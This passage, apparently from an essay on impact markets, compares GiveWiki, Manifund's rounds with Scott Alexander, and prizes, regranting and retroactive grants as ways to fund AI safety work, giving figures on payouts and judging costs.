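The average amount a project could expect then fell as the site grew. By November, the $614,401 in budgets announced in *Regrant up to USD600,000 to AI safety projects with GiveWiki* had to cover 106 projects. With at most 10% of that money moving, the average project could expect no more than about $580. Although the advertised total had risen by 57%, the incentive for a typical project had fallen by about a quarter.

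According to Drescher, the incentive was too weak to make project leaders ask participants for permission to share recordings of their talks, or design surveys about whether an event had been useful. Skipping this work made sense for them. A survey that took ten hours at $50 an hour would cost $500, so it would have had to nearly double a typical project's expected donations to pay for itself. But evaluators then had less evidence, which made their recommendations weaker and gave donors less reason to follow them.

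Drescher hoped to reach more than 100 donors with over $1 million between them, which she thought would be enough to get projects to do things like design surveys. With the same 10% and 106 projects, $1 million comes to about $940 per project. Reaching that milestone would have given projects with a realistic chance at the top few places more reason to try, but it would have changed little for the rest. The 10% was only a guess, and GoodX needed a larger share at least as much as it needed more donors.

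### Waiting for the next overhang

If GiveWiki stalled because money was scarce and good projects were easy to find, it was reasonable to wait for a funding overhang, when money is plentiful and good projects are hard to find. But an overhang also makes ordinary grants easier to get, so projects have less need for seed investors or a fundraising site. GoodX could still have helped projects too small for a rich foundation to vet, though nobody knows whether that would have been enough. During the 2022 overhang, GoodX had only a website and a prize contest to show funders, and the overhang had ended by the time GiveWiki existed.

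Waiting for the next boom also has drawbacks. Somebody has to maintain the site in the meantime, donor scores lose their value if people stop registering donations, and the founders may be busy with other things when the boom comes. In May 2026, Drescher wrote in *Dawn Drescher's Quick takes*, a forum thread she opened in 2020, that she had tried to time her own career by the same cycle, making grants at the start of a boom and earning money to give away during a bust. *What happened to impact markets* notes that new money from AI was flowing into philanthropy by then, so her search for a grantmaking role fits that plan. Her profile does not mention a relaunch of GiveWiki.

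## How to set up retroactive funding for AI safety now

The funding overhang that GoodX was waiting for has probably begun, at least for large organisations. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has granted $160 million to the nonprofit Resolution, its largest AI safety grant ever. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that everyone expects a lot more money from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that good projects are scarce. Staff at AI companies have been among Manifund's best grantmakers, and they can now fund some of their grants themselves. Manifund was raising money for its own programme when it wrote the report, so it had an interest in describing donors as rich and good projects as hard to find.

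Small projects may still be short of money. *Find funding fast*, a 2026 Manifund post about new grant programmes, lists a $1 million round whose organisers think smaller AI safety grants get the least attention from existing funders. They also want to build a public list of projects with their funding needs, endorsements and track records, which is close to what GiveWiki offered. GoodX had these conditions in mind for its market: rich funders and neglected small projects.

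Enthusiasm for such a market has not returned, even though the money has. *What happened to impact markets* reports that Manifund proposed a session on the subject at a 2026 conference whose speakers included Christiano and Alexander, and nobody signed up.

### Commit the buyer's money first

Manifund ran two rounds with Alexander that differed most in how firmly the buyer had committed. In the 2023 round, for forecasting projects, Alexander said in advance he would spend $20,000 to $40,000. About six months later he paid roughly $31,000 for 18 projects.

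In the more ambitious 2024 round, Alexander gave $1.35 million in ordinary grants to 33 applicants to ACX Grants, named after his blog Astral Codex Ten, and offered many of the others a place on an impact market. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* lists four funders that had "expressed interest" in paying for successes: the next year's ACX Grants, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund. Later accounts also include the Animal Welfare Fund. Manifund told investors that these funders together gave away roughly $5 million to $33 million a year, but it did not say how much was reserved for the certificates.

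*Manifund Q1 Retro* (2024) reports that investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects at a combined valuation of about $200,000. This bought them about a quarter of the certificates, and they would break even if the funders paid $200,000 for the whole set. That was 4% of the lowest estimate of the funders' yearly giving, so the funders could easily have afforded it.

The funders were to pay for the 2024 round in 2025. That summer, in *Apply For An ACX Grant (2025)*, Alexander admitted that he had forgotten the certificate holders until Manifund's Austin Chen reminded him, and invited them to apply for payment. In October he announced 42 new grants in *ACX Grants Results 2025*, but had not yet dealt with the certificates. Neither he nor the other funders appear to have announced a payment since, though someone may have paid privately.

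GoodX advised starting with small prizes or putting the money in escrow. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders* recommends that funders write down how they will value projects and how much they expect to pay. The 2024 delay suggests, though this is an inference, that funders should also promise a minimum total, name the person responsible for paying it, and say what will happen to any money left over. Investors could then rely on a specific promise, whereas in 2024 they had only the funders' general wealth and good reputation.

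### Choose work that somebody can judge

Alexander picked forecasting for the 2023 round because he felt qualified to judge it. The 2024 round covered everything from biotechnology to chicken welfare law, and Manifund found that investors struggled to compare the projects. That round also had a selection problem, because Alexander had already funded many of the obviously good applicants. Gitcoin's *Impact Measurement* reports that Optimism's third round included 644 projects, too many for voters to assess thoroughly, and that its later, narrower rounds were easier to evaluate.

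GoodX was right to narrow its scope from all forum posts to AI safety, but AI safety is still too broad for one panel. A specialist in the internal workings of language models may know little about European regulation. A first round could cover a narrower topic, such as replications of published results on deception in AI models, so that two or three specialists could read every entry. This is also an inference, but it follows closely from what happened in all three programmes.

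A narrow round can also reduce payments for work that would have happened without them. A reader of *What happened to impact markets* expected that most of the work a market paid for would have happened anyway, and suggested limiting a round to graduates of a particular fellowship. Manifund replied that this seemed reasonable, but that at some point such a market becomes a prize. Manifund still hopes for a single system that could reward impact in every cause.

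Retroactive funding that turns into a prize still suits a funder with one problem to solve. But the funder needs to reach people before they start work, which GoodX's contest mostly failed to do. Asking entrants to register a short plan before they begin would exclude most finished work, though some people would register things they already meant to do.

### Choose the legal form

A funder who pays a prize directly to a researcher doesn't need to create anything that investors can trade, so probably avoids the securities problems that stopped GoodX's certificates. Manifund has tried two ways of including investors. In 2023 it accepted only accredited investors, who needed a net worth above $1 million or an income above $200,000. In 2024 anyone could invest, but could only donate the proceeds to charity, according to Alexander (quoted in the wiki entry *Manifund*). Somebody who invested $100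 in a project that doubled in value would have $200 to donate.

The charitable version lets the poorly paid former colleague who knows the researcher best take part. It also removes personal profit, which was supposed to motivate that colleague to evaluate the project. Some of the people Manifund gave small investment budgets strongly disliked being asked to seek a profit, so removing it may not matter much among existing donors, but it would matter to a funder who hoped to attract professional investors.

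Manifund now prefers ordinary companies. It argues in *What happened to impact markets* that small trials did not justify their complexity, and that founders could get many of the same benefits from a standard company or a public benefit corporation. A small funder could buy shares early, and a large one could later award the company a prize or buy its services. Courts and investors already know how to handle shares and founders' pay. Manifund has started Surplus, an incubator for software companies of this kind, and raised $1.5 million for its first batch.

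Suppose a fund pays $100,000 for 10% of a new company that builds tests for AI deception, and a foundation later awards the company a $1 million prize. If the company distributes the whole prize to its shareholders, the fund gets its $100,000 back. But the company will probably want to spend the prize on more tests. Then the fund owns 10% of a richer company but has received no cash. A large funder could solve this by buying shares at a higher price, including some from the early investors.

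Setting up a company suits a team that plans several years of work and has something to sell, but makes little sense for a researcher who needs $10,000 to write one paper. Share prices also rise with expected profits, so unless the prizes are large, investors will favour companies with paying customers over those that do the most for safety. Many AI safety organisations are nonprofits and cannot issue shares. If nobody has promised to pay for good results, a company's investors also face the same uncertainty as certificate holders.

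Alexander has been moving in the same direction more cautiously. Some earlier grantees had become valuable companies, so he planned to replace some of his 2025 grants with agreements that give ACX Grants a claim on shares if the project becomes a startup. In *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds*, he worries about the legal work and about conflicts of interest when a charity owns shares in one company and must decide whether to fund its competitor.

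### Fix the date and the price

For the 2024 round, funders were to use the payout formula from GoodX's argument for the market, counting the grant they would have made in advance as the cost. The formula only works if people agree on the probability of success.

For AI Safety Tokyo, a study group that offered a certificate for its first year, the payment would depend heavily on which probability was used. The group held 47 weekly meetings with an average of seven people, and its organiser compared the work with university groups whose organisers earn at least $60,000 a year. He put the group's chance of surviving its first year at 96%, its chance of succeeding at perhaps 50%, and its chance of doing as well as it did at 20%, though he said he had made up the last figure. Dividing an advance grant of $60,000 by these probabilities gives payments of $62,500, $120,000 and $300,000. The project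 page shows no bids.

The rule also fails for projects that the funder would have turned down. A project might cost $10,000 and have, in the funder's view, a 1% chance of doing $100,000 worth of good. The funder would refuse a grant, since the expected value is only $1,000, but a better-informed investor funds the project and it succeeds. When Manifund announced the round on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter asked about a case like this. A Manifund employee thought that the funder should pay the full $100,000, but said that each funder might handle such cases differently. The commenter worried that investors would expect one rule and get a less generous one. He also pointed out that a funder who always pays the full value gains nothing from the purchase.

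By 2025 Alexander himself called the promised standard "meaningless/underspecified", because a finished project has a track record and a proposal doesn't. He considered asking experts what the results were worth, or somehow disguising finished projects as new proposals.

A better solution, again an inference, is to record the odds at the start. When an entrant registers a plan, an evaluator writes down its likely cost and chance of success, and the funder promises to pay the cost divided by that chance if the work meets the standard. The funder should also set a maximum, because a plan with a 1% chance would otherwise earn 100 times its cost if it succeeded. GoodX's method of paying what it would cost to commission the same work is simpler and good enough for rewarding finished work, but the payment is too low to persuade someone to start a project that may fail.

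One fixed evaluation date is better than monthly evaluations. Manifund tried monthly evaluations in a fund for projects serving users of the prediction market Manifold. Project creators found the comments useful, but nobody accepted an offer before the final round because the early offers covered only the work done so far. The judges took part less each month, and the last evaluation was a month late. Unfinished projects should be an exception to the fixed date. In the 2023 round, one judge valued an unfinished project at $50,000, while the median valuation was $1,000. Alexander let its holders choose between $1,000 immediately and up to $10,000 after a later evaluation.

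### Budget for the judging

The 2023 round paid $31,000 to 18 projects, an average of about $1,700 each, and five judges assessed them. If a judge's time is worth $50 an hour, the cost of judging a project quickly approaches the payment.

| Time each of five judges spends | Judging cost per project | Share of the average payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $250 | 15% |
| 3 hours | $750 | 44% |
| 8 hours | $2,000 | 116% |

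An hour may be enough to assess a podcast about forecasting, but a technical paper could easily take three. If five judges each spend three hours, the average payment would have to be at least $7,500 to keep the cost of assessment below 10%. With two judges, it could be $3,000. A market adds the cost of the investors' own research. If three people each spend two hours on a project before investing, that adds $300 and raises the total cost in the one-hour case to 32% of the payment.

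Manifund hopes that language models will reduce these costs. It asked Claude to rank its past grants, and six of the model's top eight were also on Manifund's own list of successes. That shows agreement with Manifund's opinion, which is enough to justify using a model to sort entries before people read them. But if the model decided who got paid, entrants would learn to tailor their entries to it.

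### Screen for harm before the work starts

Alexander's safeguards for the 2024 round resembled GoodX's. The wiki entry *impact market* reproduces his plan to screen out projects that might do severe harm before investors could see them, and to encourage the final funders not to reward anything that could have caused harm. The screening mattered most for AI safety projects, which he expected to end up on the market more often than others because he found them hard to judge and had possible conflicts of interest.

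An AI safety funder should recruit a specialist screener to write an assessment of each project's possible harm when the entrant registers. The final judges can then consult an opinion written before the outcome was known. This doesn't protect against people who do dangerous work before contacting the funder, so the announcement also has to say what the funder will never pay for. For example, a prize for getting around a model's safeguards could require entrants to report their methods privately and disqualify anyone who publishes them first. These details are inferences, but GoodX and Manifund share the principle of screening early.

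### Decide whether to involve investors

GoodX concluded from its contest that it needed seed investors, but Manifund's rounds give reasons to wait before recruiting them. In 2023, investors put in $33,220, and the buyers valued all the certificates, including the shares that founders had kept, at about $31,000. Only three of the 18 projects made money for their investors, two of them because Alexander and Chen raised their offers above the judges' valuations. The best investment was $300 for a course on rationality at the University of Maryland, which the judges valued at $7,500. The teacher had sold the whole certificate, so the gain went to the investor.

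Investors also chose differently from the buyers, spending $8,000 on subsidising prediction markets, which the judges did not particularly want. The investors were amateurs in a small experiment, so this is weak evidence of how experts would do with large sums at stake. But Manifund's review of its 2023 programmes found little sign that investors were seeking out good projects and helping them, which was the main reason for involving investors.

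In 2024 Manifund had so few investors that it gave 24 people $500 each to invest, plus an extra $5,000 to one of them. The total, $17,000, was equal to about a third of the money the 12 funded projects raised. In the fund for Manifold users, the best projects had received no investment, and Manifund concluded that "a simple prize would have worked just as well". An automated trading system did not help much either, because it overpriced every project.

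The first AI safety round should therefore have no outside investors and no resale. The funder can add investors later if good registered plans fail to start for lack of money and people outside the foundation offer to pay for them.

### Prizes, grants, regranting or a market

| Method | Who pays at the start | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prize | The entrant | The funder can describe the result, and capable people can afford to try |
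| Retroactive grant without investors | The recipient or an earlier donor | Good work already exists, and its authors would use more money well |
| Regranting | The funder, through chosen individuals | People need money to begin, and the funder knows good judges of talent |
| Full market | Seed investors | Payouts are large and certain, and investors know more than the funder |

AI Safety Tokyo is a good candidate for a retroactive grant. Its organiser paid for the first year himself, so it is too late for an investor to help make that year happen, but a funder who liked the results could pay for them and make a second year easier. When a reader suggested generous retroactive payments, Manifund replied that it had never made really large ones but would be keen to help a donor who wanted to.

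A prize alone is a poor way to help a researcher who cannot pay next month's rent. Regranting solves that problem, and Manifund has much more experience with it than with certificates. Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* recommends regranting for early projects that need money quickly. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. The first budgets should probably be small. In the 2023 round, several busy experts with about $400,000 each left much of it unspent until the last weeks of the year, while people with about $50,000 were more active.

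Manifund's favourite example is Timaeus, a research group that received its first $143,000 from regrantors and other donors in 2023 and later merged with Resolution. Manifund calculates from the $160 million grant that this stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its whole regranting programme has cost. Manifund chose a single success for this calculation and valued it by what another funder paid, which doesn't measure how much safer it made anyone. But the example does show that a regrantor can find a project years before a large foundation is ready to spend heavily on it.

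Regranting can also include a retroactive reward. Manifund raises the budgets of people whose grants turn out well, as GoodX hoped large funders would do for its top donors. A funder with $500,000 could split $300,000 among six regrantors and keep $200,000 to pay for finished work, including work by people the regrantors had supported. Researchers would get money when they needed it, and the funder would learn which regrantors to trust with more money next time.

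A full market becomes attractive when the funder has far more good projects than regrantors can consider and can promise payouts large enough to cover everyone's research. A foundation with $50 million for AI safety results could afford to test whether a market would attract skilled investors.
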